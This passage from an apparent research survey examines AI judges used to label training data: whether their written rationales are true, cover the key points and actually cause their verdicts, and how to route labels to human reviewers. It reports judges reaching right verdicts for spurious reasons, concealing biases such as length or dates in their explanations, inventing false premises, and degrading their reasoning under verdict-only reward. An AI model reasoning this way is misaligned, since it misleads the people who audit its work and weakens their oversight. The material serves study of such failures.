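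RM-R1 first learns to imitate about 9,000 pieces of reasoning from stronger models, then trains by reinforcement learning on 64,000 labelled pairs, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. For the first stage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the initial reasoning but reached the wrong verdict in about a quarter of cases. Chen and colleagues gave those cases to OpenAI's o3 together with the correct verdict, and o3 rewrote the reasoning to match. Most of these cases were the harder chat questions, where a plausible but mistaken reason is also hardest to detect.

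Unlike Con-J, RM-R1 does seem to benefit from its reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to give verdicts alone:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| RM-R1 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The difference is negligible on RewardBench and larger on RMB and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite a polished style. Con-J's rationales may have been too short to help, at no more than about 500 tokens compared with up to 8,192 for RM-R1, or its test questions may have been too easy. The comparison changes the training algorithm as well as the reasoning, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Model size also matters, since the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scores 85.2 on RewardBench, slightly below Con-J.

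RM-R1's rationales look more careful than Con-J's, but the reward does not check them. Chen and colleagues illustrate their quality with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A version trained without the imitation stage preferred a bare list of symptoms because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and chose the other answer, partly because the list included vision loss, which it called not typical of the disease. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and vision loss is a recognised complication, yet Chen and colleagues present the objection as a correctly identified inaccuracy. A reviewer without medical knowledge would probably have accepted it too.

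## Testing the judge's explanations

Before people can audit labels by reading a judge's rationales, someone has to test the rationales. They can fail in three ways. A rationale can make a false claim about the responses, as when RM-R1 treated a real complication of sickle-cell disease as an error. It can be true but not support the verdict, like praise for a formula that both answers to the prism problem use. Or it can be true and relevant but play no part in the verdict, for example when the judge picks an answer because it is longer and then writes a sensible justification that doesn't mention length.

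A careful reader can catch false and irrelevant reasons by comparing the rationale with the responses, but finding out what caused the verdict requires experiments on the judge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from valid, or correct, reasoning. If a judge chose Answer 1 for its length and wrote "Answer 1 is longer", its rationale would be faithful even though the reason was bad, and a reviewer would easily spot the bias.

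### Comparing the judge's reasons with an expert's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those human experts gave for the same choices. They took 250 pairs from each of the four areas of HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators explain their choices in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, keeping those that cite something concrete and dropping vague or repeated ones. The researchers then kept only the pairs with three to seven points.

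The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. Another language model compares every human reason with every reason from the judge and scores each match from 0 to 1. A human reason scores 0 if the judge leaves it out, contradicts it or mentions it only in general terms. Each reason can count in only one match, so one broad remark from the judge can't count as a match for several human reasons.

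Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for human reason $i$ and judge's reason $j$, let $\pi$ be a set of one-to-one matches, and let $|R_h|$ be the number of human reasons. The result for one pair of responses is

$$\frac{1}{|R_h|}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}.$$

The judge's rationale consistency is the share of a human expert's reasons that also appear in the judge's rationale, averaged over all pairs.

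In one example, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, on the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three slogans that named the product. The expert preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, but their reasons were very different:

| Expert's reason | o3-mini | o3 |
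|---|---|---|
| A never names Tips | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 | 3/4 |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which promised slogans under 100 characters. It did not check whether B kept the promise or whether A broke the limit. A reviewer who read only o3-mini's rationale would have learned almost nothing about which response did what the user asked.

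The expert's list is open to dispute, though. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters, but only if the hashtags count. The first has 119 characters with them and 95 without. A judge that didn't count the hashtags would miss one of the expert's reasons without making an obvious mistake.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 leading models from the preceding year, and the best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Models with similar accuracy often had very different scores. For example, o3-mini chose the right response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

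A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would give. A limit on how many reasons the judge may list can also lower the score. If the judge may list only five and the expert gave seven, the highest possible score is 5/7, or 0.71. The score measures only how many of the expert's reasons the judge found, so false statements elsewhere in the judge's list don't lower it.

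The measure is at least stable. Scores hardly changed when the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 instead of a weaker Qwen model for the matching. The models' ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs from different annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that developers won't change those goals. o3-mini's praise for emoji is not evidence that it has hidden goals or intends to deceive.

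### How training on verdicts makes the reasons worse

When Wang and colleagues trained a judge only on whether its verdicts were right, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. Con-J's rationales also agreed less with its verdicts as training progressed.

The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% of reasons to 62%. They suggest that careful checking earned the judge little extra reward, so training favoured easier cues that produced nearly as many correct verdicts.

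Their remedy, RationaleRM, rewards the judge for its reasons as well. The reward uses average precision, a measure from search engine research that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \times \mathbb{I}(k).$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons, and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match. $P@k$ is 1 at the first match, 1 at the second, and 3/4 at the fourth place, so the reward is

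$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.75}{4} \approx 0.69.$$

If the same three reasons had come second, third and fifth, the reward would be only 0.44, although rationale consistency would be 3/4 in both cases. The researchers set the reward to 0 if the verdict is wrong. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose from 0.25 to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The judges also became more accurate. On JudgeBench, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1, compared with 70.0 when trained on verdicts alone, and a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0, compared with 75.7.

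The improvement in the reasons did not carry over well to other material. On creative writing, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. Training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.17, so the new reward mainly prevented a decline.

### Other sources of reference reasons

Another team at Alibaba studied the same problem at the same time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed reasons behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small RM-R1 model's. Models hardly ever gave flawed reasons for correct answers to mathematics problems. A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, far more often than a model that guesses the answer to a mathematics problem.

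The team also tested whether AI models can tell good reasons from bad ones without help. They labelled 49 of a judge's critiques as sound or unsound and had three models do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the researchers instead measured how much each critique's core arguments overlapped with a person's, these figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small, but the differences are large and suggest that human reasons are valuable even when an AI model does the checking.

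Their method, RM-NLHF, gives a correct verdict a bonus if its core arguments overlap enough with a person's. Most preference data come without written reasons, so the team trained a second model to predict the bonus for those pairs, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. Across seven benchmarks, adding the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the second average as 64.8%, but its seven scores don't add up to that.)

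In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use an AI model to write the reference reasons. In their example, someone froze during a presentation, and a judge rightly prefers the more comforting reply, but only because it has bullet points. They call this "spurious correctness", a better name than "deceptive alignment".

R-Align trains a judge on its reasons as well as its verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro was given the right label for each pair and wrote a reference explanation, which for HelpSteer3 pairs combined the reasons that people had given. A second model then decided whether the judge had found the key difference, and the judge earned a reward only if both its verdict and its reasons passed. On HelpSteer3, 40% of a 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts rested on wrong reasons before training, a failure called spurious correctness. The share was 47% after training on verdicts alone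 and 29% after training with R-Align.

A newer method keeps more of the detail in human explanations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use 12,000 of them to train a model that writes a list of key points for any pair. A checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's rationale. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the three counts, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

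If a rationale covers three of four points and omits the fourth, it scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it gets the fourth point wrong, it scores 6/8, or 0.75. The lower score for an error suits an audit, because a false statement can mislead a reviewer more than an omission.

If a judge fails every attempt at a pair, EnGRICH shows it which points it missed or got wrong and lets it try again. Unlike Con-J's hints, these don't name the winner, although a point such as "Answer 2 divides incorrectly" reveals it. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on all seven of their benchmarks.

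| Method | Source of the reference reasons | What a correct verdict earns |
|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM | Human experts | The average precision of its reasons |
| RM-NLHF | Human experts, with predicted scores where there are no written reasons | 1, plus a bonus if the reasons overlap enough |
| R-Align | Gemini 3 Pro, drawing on human reasons where they exist | 1 if the reasons match, otherwise 0 |
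| EnGRICH | A model trained on human explanations | 1, plus a bonus that depends on the key points covered |

### Whether good reasons matter in use

Lai and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a judge's reasons predict how useful the judge is. They trained the same chatbot with each of two judges that had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B (74.1%) and RRM-32B (74.7%). The chatbot improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B, although its reward rose steadily in both cases. Spurious correctness was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B.

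Across the judges tested, the trained chatbot's average performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of pairs for which the judge gave both the right verdict and the right reasons, but 0.37 with the share for which the verdict was right, whatever the reasons. The correlations are based on only a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same two models, so their exact values mean little, but the difference between them is still striking.

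Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a reviewer could learn from rationales. Out of 100 HelpSteer3 labels, Qwen3-14B gets about 74 right, 44 of them with sound reasons and 30 without. In the RM-NLHF study, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed reasons. A reviewer who could reliably recognise unsound reasons would therefore flag about 56 labels, made up of the 26 wrong ones and the 30 that are right for unsound reasons. Nearly half of the flagged labels would be wrong, a useful improvement on reading labels at random, where about a quarter would be. But the graders in these studies could compare the judge's reasons with reference reasons, which a reviewer usually doesn't have.

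### Checking reasons without a reference

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCert, a method that checks a judge's rationale against the responses themselves and gives it three scores. It checks the responses because a rationale that resembles an expert's can still rest on a false claim, and one that differs can still be right.

Soundness measures whether the rationale's claims are true and its inferences follow. A program breaks the rationale into claims and records which ones depend on which. A conclusion can't score higher than the lowest-scoring claim it depends on. For example, if a judge calls Answer 2 unreliable because it uses the wrong formula, but the formula is right, both the claim about the formula and the conclusion that Answer 2 is unreliable score low.

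Coverage measures whether the rationale deals with the issues that matter. A language model reads the responses and lists up to six of these issues, without seeing the rationale or the verdict. As in RationaleRM, one broad remark can't count as covering several issues.

Decision support measures whether the verified reasons are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$ and a value between −1 (the second response is better) and 1 (the first is better). The reasons may narrow this value to a range from $L_k$ to $U_k$. With $v = 1$ for a verdict in favour of the first response and $v = -1$ for the second, the margin is

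$$B = \sum_k \omega_k \min(v L_k,\; v U_k),$$

and the score is $(1+B)/2$. If the rationale does not address a criterion, DeCert assumes the worst and counts its full weight against the verdict.

For science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a judge establishes only that Answer 1 to the prism problem is correct and Answer 2 is not, the margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the verdict lacks support. If the judge adds that both answers follow the instructions equally well, the margin becomes 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, and the verdict passes. Most people would say that the wrong height is enough to decide between the answers, so these weights require more explanation than a reviewer needs.

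The scores detect different problems. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and arrives at about five minutes. Two rationales favoured A, but one described the five-minute answer as "factually correct" and criticised mainly its presentation. Both scored 1.00 for decision support because each consistently supported A. The mistaken rationale scored 0.23 for soundness, against 0.94 for the other.

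Sun and colleagues then planted flaws in 2,000 rationales and counted how often each score fell noticeably. The combined score is the geometric mean of the three, so a very low score on one measure drags down the total:

| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key reasons removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
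| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Missing reasons are the hardest flaw to catch, partly because the model that lists the important issues found only 29% of the issues that people had marked in a separate test. The checks also raise false alarms. When the researchers added a true advantage of the losing response to an explanation, the combined score fell noticeably in 16.5% of cases, so training judges on that score may discourage them from admitting that a verdict was close.

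DeCert can also use pairs on which every sampled judgment is right, which Con-J's sorting could not use. It trains the judge to prefer the best-supported rationale for these pairs to the worst. On RM-Bench, a judge built on Llama reached an accuracy of 67.0 with DeCert, up from 63.3 with training on verdicts alone, and one built on Qwen reached 76.2, up from 73.5.

### Editing a response to see whether the reasons change

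A judge can write convincing reasons without reading the responses closely. To test for this, Sun and colleagues made small edits that changed an important issue in one response from each of 1,000 pairs, then had the judge write a new rationale. In the prism problem, such an edit could correct Answer 2's height from 5 to 6. A new rationale that still reported a calculation error would not reflect the edit.

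After training with DeCert, the Llama judge updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. The share of its rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. For the Qwen judge, updates rose from 87.2% to 93.4% and repeated false claims fell from 30.5% to 7.3%. Qwen's two figures before training add up to more than 100%, so some rationales must have both reflected the change and repeated the old claim.

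This is good evidence that the trained judges base their explanations on the responses, but it is not evidence that they base their verdicts on those explanations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not establish faithfulness. A judge could correctly drop its remark about the calculation and still choose the longer answer.

### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

A more direct test is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to pairs of responses, then swapped the labels. For example, one response might be marked as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. They tested six models on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing.

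Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual answers by 30 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing by 71 points, but none of their rationales in these tests mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B's choices shifted by 32 points on factual answers, where 57% of its rationales mentioned the date, and by 29 points on creative writing, where only 5% did.

A date might be relevant to judging a factual answer, but then the rationale should mention it. Marioriyad and colleagues also tested labels for the supposed author, such as "human" or "LLM", and these almost never appeared in the rationales either. They conclude that people who audit by reading rationales would miss much of this bias.

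Newer judges may be more candid, since these models are now fairly old and gave their verdicts before their reasons.

A false label can affect a judge's explanation even when it doesn't change the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries from language models with summaries from simpler programs that copy sentences out of the text. The judges saw no labels, true labels or reversed ones. Where the verdict stayed the same, the wording of the explanations still shifted substantially towards the false label.

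To address this, the judge can first write notes on each summary, citing passages from the source. It cannot change the notes afterwards, and it scores the summaries from the notes alone. Tapwal and colleagues, who propose this method, report that it made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. A developer could go further and give the notes to a second model that has never seen the responses, so that its verdict could depend on the responses only through the notes. The first model could still slant the notes towards one response.

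Having a judge write its reasons before its verdict does not guarantee that the reasons determine the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to measure a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities of the possible verdict words. The attempt failed because the judge had already committed to a verdict in its written reasoning, and the verdict word only repeated it. That reasoning may itself reflect a choice the judge made before writing it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to force a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it. These were general language models, not judges, but judges are not an obvious exception.

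Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it keeps a consistent position and has a causal influence on the answer. For the prism problem, a researcher could replace "Answer 2 contains a calculation error" with "Answer 2's calculation is correct" and let the judge finish. If the judge still chose Answer 1, the original sentence was not necessary for the verdict. That might be a good sign, because the judge can detect the wrong height directly from Answer 2, but it would mean that the rationale did more to describe the error than to determine the verdict.

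Rewarding right answers does not guarantee that the reasoning affects the answer (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026). Rewarding reasons that look good has a similar limit, because a reward model given only text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification written afterwards (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). This limit applies to RationaleRM, R-Align, RM-NLHF and DeCert, which all score the text of a rationale.

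A rationale may be good enough for an audit if it helps people predict what the judge will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests explanations this way for language models in general. An AI evaluator sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The same design would work with human reviewers. If a judge says it chose Answer 1 for its arithmetic, a reviewer should be able to predict that the judge will still choose Answer 1 after someone shortens that answer.

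### What a judge's verdict leaves out

A judge can have the information it needs and still give the wrong verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on the harder part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. Their verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers cancelled out the effect of answer order. The researchers then used human labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When applied to the same judges' activity, the probe agreed with human labels 84.6% of the time.

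Much of that success came from surface features. Always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. So the judges' internal activity contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

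The gap between the probe and the judges' verdicts depends heavily on the data. The probe beat the raw verdicts on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 12 percentage points. But averaging each judge's verdicts over both answer orders is a much easier fix, and the probe did slightly worse than those averaged verdicts on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. The probe helped most where length alone strongly predicted the human label. It had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

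A probe can show that a preference is decodable from a judge's activity, and altering that activity can show that it influences the verdict. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments, such alterations did change verdicts. For example, switching off a few components reduced the judges' bias towards one position by 33% to 54%. Neither result shows that a judge used the information the probe found, and the researchers leave that question open. The probe also learned what to look for from human labels, so it would be too strong to say that the judge "knew" the right answer and hid it.

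Their study examined verdicts, not rationales, but it is relevant to anyone who reads rationales to find errors. Position and length affected the verdicts through internal pathways that the researchers could locate and alter, and a judge can give reasons that mention neither influence.

### If the human reasons are made up

RationaleRM and RM-NLHF treat the reasons people give as the standard for a judge's explanations. But people may confabulate those reasons from general theories that outsiders share, as the experiment with the job applicant's file suggested. A language model trained on human writing has presumably learned the same theories. An annotator and a judge may both prefer an answer because it is longer, yet write that it is more accurate. Rewarding the judge for matching the annotator's reason would then teach it to repeat a plausible but false explanation.

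Lai and colleagues consider a related worry, that several explanations could be valid for the same choice. They answer that strong models nearly always agree with the reference reasons, which suggests that the underlying logic is fairly objective. But models that had learned to give the same explanations would also agree. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best result, with spurious correctness of only 5.6% on HelpSteer3, also wrote the references and graded the matches.

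The best reply is that an audit only needs the expert's reasons to be true of the responses and relevant to which is better, even if they did not cause the expert's choice. For example, anyone can check whether an advertisement names Tips, whatever led the expert to prefer that advertisement. Wang and colleagues also dropped vague reasons, which are the easiest to make up and the hardest to check.

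Some evidence supports this reply. JudgeBench tests whether judges recognise correct answers and does not depend on the opinions of the HelpSteer3 annotators. Judges that learned from those annotators' reasons scored 6 to 9 points higher on it than judges that learned from verdicts alone, which would be surprising if the reasons were merely plausible. DeCert also supports the reply, because its judge's reasons moved closer to human ones, from 0.21 to 0.26 on an average-precision score, even though it uses no human reasons in training. Checking reasons against the responses therefore seems to favour some of the same reasons as checking them against people's explanations.

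The reply works less well for matters of taste, because nobody can check whether a poem is "more moving" the way they can count characters. It also doesn't address faithfulness, since an expert and a judge can give the same true and relevant reason even if it influenced neither of them. Developers can reduce the first problem by checking each human reason against the responses before using it as a reference. To find influences that neither the expert nor the judge mentions, such as length, they have to edit the responses and see which way the verdicts change.

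## Choosing which labels people check

Suppose a judge has labelled 100,000 pairs and 10% of its labels are wrong. If reviewers have time to check 2,000 labels and pick them at random, they will find about 200 of the 10,000 mistakes. To find more, developers have to predict which labels need a person to check them. Researchers call this routing, which means deciding for each item whether to use a human or an AI label.

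Using a person's label instead of the judge's helps when the judge is wrong and the person is right, and does harm in the reverse case. Most routing signals estimate how likely the judge is to be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. Random checks are still useful because they give an unbiased estimate of the judge's error rate and can find mistakes that no signal predicts.

### Low confidence

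The simplest signal is the judge's own confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested it with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. They kept JEV's verdict if its probability was at least 0.9, and otherwise asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They sent GPT-6 Astra 31.5% of the 1,610 pairs, which included 85% of JEV's mistakes. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

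Confidence can't flag mistakes that the judge is sure about. Researchers often measure a confidence signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. JEV's AUROC was 0.84 when the two answers shared a style and 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborate. When JEV had to judge whether general answers contained invented facts, with no source to check them against, it was right only 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.50.

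The best threshold depends on the data. A threshold of 0.9 escalated 25% of the pairs from RewardBench but 65% of the harder pairs from JudgeBench. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that uses a sample of human-labelled items to set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts very probably stays below a level the developer chooses. If the judge is still unsure after a web search, the method flags the item for human review. The experiments include no reviewers, so the guarantee covers only the verdicts accepted without human review.

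### Disagreement between orders and between judges

A developer can also run the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and flag any pair on which the verdict changes. The second call costs far less than a human label. For JEV, this check adds little information beyond the confidence score, because the verdict changed on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9. It is more useful for judges that change their verdicts even at high confidence. About half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals came at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and averaging its probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91.

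If two judges disagree on a pair that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. But agreement between judges is weak evidence that a label is right, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 items on which another judge had been confidently wrong. They repeated the mistake in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if the judges' errors were independent. A reviewer who sees only the labels on which judges disagree will miss most mistakes of this kind.

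### Subject matter

JEV did about as well as GPT-6 on chat quality and on refusals of harmful requests, where a judge can tell which response is better by reading them. It trailed GPT-6 by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where the judge has to work something out. A developer could therefore send all the mathematics to another checker. GPT-6 was a good checker for JEV because it is better at mathematics than JEV, but a typical crowdworker may not be.

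Developers can also sort pairs by how subjective they are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes building preference data with people and AI models, where the prompts for the AI labellers include each pair's task category, objectivity and controversiality. A developer could use similar tags to compare human and AI labels on each kind of pair before deciding which kinds to send to people.

### A flawed rationale as a warning

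Confidence is harder to measure for judges that write rationales. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that when a judge wrote its answer in a structured format, the probability of the verdict word was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases, whether the verdict was right or wrong. So they looked for warning signs in the judge's reasoning.

In VERDI, a judge checks AI-written text against a source document, such as a CV. It lists the claims in the text, reaches a conclusion on each and then gives a verdict. VERDI measures how many of these steps support the verdict, how evenly the claims are split, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. It combines these measures with simpler features, such as the length of the reasoning and the number of words like "however", to produce a confidence score.

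VERDI flagged 22.9% of the verdicts and caught 87.7% of the errors when the task was to check details such as dates and quantities. 97.1% of the verdicts it did not flag were right. Across three kinds of check, it flagged 17% to 23% of the verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

It's less clear that flaws in the reasoning explain this result. On FEVER, a public fact-checking test, 59% of the errors came with reasoning that mostly supported the verdict. Contradictions between the steps and the verdict, used alone, had an AUROC of only 0.53 on the same test, while the simpler features reached 0.69. Sound reasoning can also look inconsistent. If a CV summary makes three claims and one is false, the judge is right to reject the summary even though two of the three checks came out positive.

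Qi and colleagues state that VERDI does not apply to comparisons between two responses. The closest evidence for preference labels comes from Con-J, whose verdicts were wrong far more often than usual when the rationale did not match them. An inconsistent rationale is therefore a promising signal that a label needs checking. But people did not check the flagged labels in that study, so we don't know how many they would have corrected. The signal would also miss cases where a judge chose an answer for its length and then wrote a coherent defence of it.

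### Learning where human labels help

A developer can also skip these signals and measure directly which human labels improve the final model. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hybrid Preferences* with a router called HyPER.

The researchers started with MultiPref, about 10,000 response pairs with both human and AI labels. They built many versions of the same training data, each with human labels on a different selection of pairs and AI labels on the rest. They trained a reward model on each version and tested it on RewardBench. They also fitted a second model to predict the RewardBench score from features of the pairs with human labels, such as how complex the prompts are and how similar the responses are.

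Suppose reward models score higher when moderately complex prompts have human labels, but not when trivial prompts do. The predictor learns to predict higher scores when people label the moderately complex prompts. For a new data set, HyPER compares ways to divide the labeling between people and AI, and picks the one with the highest predicted score. The developer then collects human labels only for the pairs assigned to people.

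Reward models trained on HyPER's mixture of labels scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. When the reward models picked the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the improvement was 2 to 3%. The method also worked on data sets and base models that the researchers had not used to fit the predictor.

Human labels helped most on prompts with a moderate safety concern or moderate complexity, probably because AI labels are already good on easy prompts and annotators also struggle with the hardest ones. If so, sending people the hardest pairs is a mistake.

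HyPER has the best published result for routing preference labels, but fitting its predictor takes many training runs and thousands of pairs labeled by both people and AI. The predictor is also fitted to benchmark scores, which may differ from what a developer's users want. The AI labels date from 2024, and newer judges may need human help on different pairs.

### How much people could add

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of routing so far on tasks related to AI safety. Their goal was complementarity, where people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight data sets. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages from an AI system, deciding whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous request, and picking the reply that a user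 had preferred. Three people answered each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items and the human committees on 62.5%. Their answers fell into four groups:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| AI wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would use the human answer on the 12.7% of items where only people were right, and so reach 78.0%. A real router will also pick some of the 15.5% where people would replace a right answer with a wrong one. If it captures a share $u$ of the useful corrections and a share $h$ of the harmful ones, its gain over the AI in percentage points is

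$$\text{gain} = 12.7\,u - 15.5\,h.$$

A router that includes half of the useful corrections and 40% of the harmful ones gains $6.35 - 6.20 = 0.15$ points. To gain five points with the same useful corrections, it could include only about 9% of the harmful ones. Sending people a random fifth of the items would lose about 0.6 points.

The 78.0% ceiling also overstates how much people know that the AI doesn't. On questions with two options, coin tosses would be right on half of the AI's mistakes. Paired with an AI that is 65.3% accurate, they would give a ceiling of 82.7%, but no router could predict which tosses would be right.

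Some of the human corrections were clearly not due to chance. In one task, a trading agent reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and made the opposite error only twice. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, and the reverse happened twice.

### Why the routers gained so little

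Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups, which combined different data sets, confidence signals and pairings of people with Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash. Even when they counted only the routing rule that did best on the test items in each set-up, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. When the test items were pooled, however, the best router for Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet.

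Results varied by task. These are the accuracies with Sonnet and unassisted people, using the best of three routing rules:

| Test items | Sonnet | People | Router | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need a web search | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Cultural knowledge | 72.8% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| Deceptive messages | 46.6% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| Household robot requests | 78.3% | 84.7% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
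| Preferred replies | 53.4% | 46.1% | 53.2% | 70.4% |

For the household robot, using the human answer every time would have beaten the router by more than five points. Sonnet was often confidently wrong on the dangerous requests. In 39 cases where people were right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, so a router that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer.

Low AI confidence also wasn't a reliable sign that people would do better. When Sonnet's five answers to a cultural question were split, people won 33 of the disagreements and Sonnet won 17. On reasoning puzzles with split answers, Sonnet won 17 and people won 11. But a confidence threshold did work in the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026).

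Two of the three routing rules used the raters' confidence as well as the AI's, so a developer would have to collect the human answer before deciding whether to use it, which saves no human time. The third rule needed only the AI's confidence, but with Gemini it routed just 54 of 3,163 items to people and captured 15 of the 418 useful corrections.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini choose whether a person or the AI should answer each question, using written rules about what people had been good at in an earlier study. Average accuracy with these choices was about a point lower than with the AI alone. Adding worked examples to GPT-5.4-mini's instructions changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. Routers that used the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, also did not consistently beat whichever source, people or the AI, was more accurate.

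Shi and colleagues' results are less encouraging than HyPER's, but the two projects measured different things. HyPER was judged by the reward model it produced, which can average out many random label errors. Shi and colleagues scored each answer separately, so every harmful correction counted in full.

### Help that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

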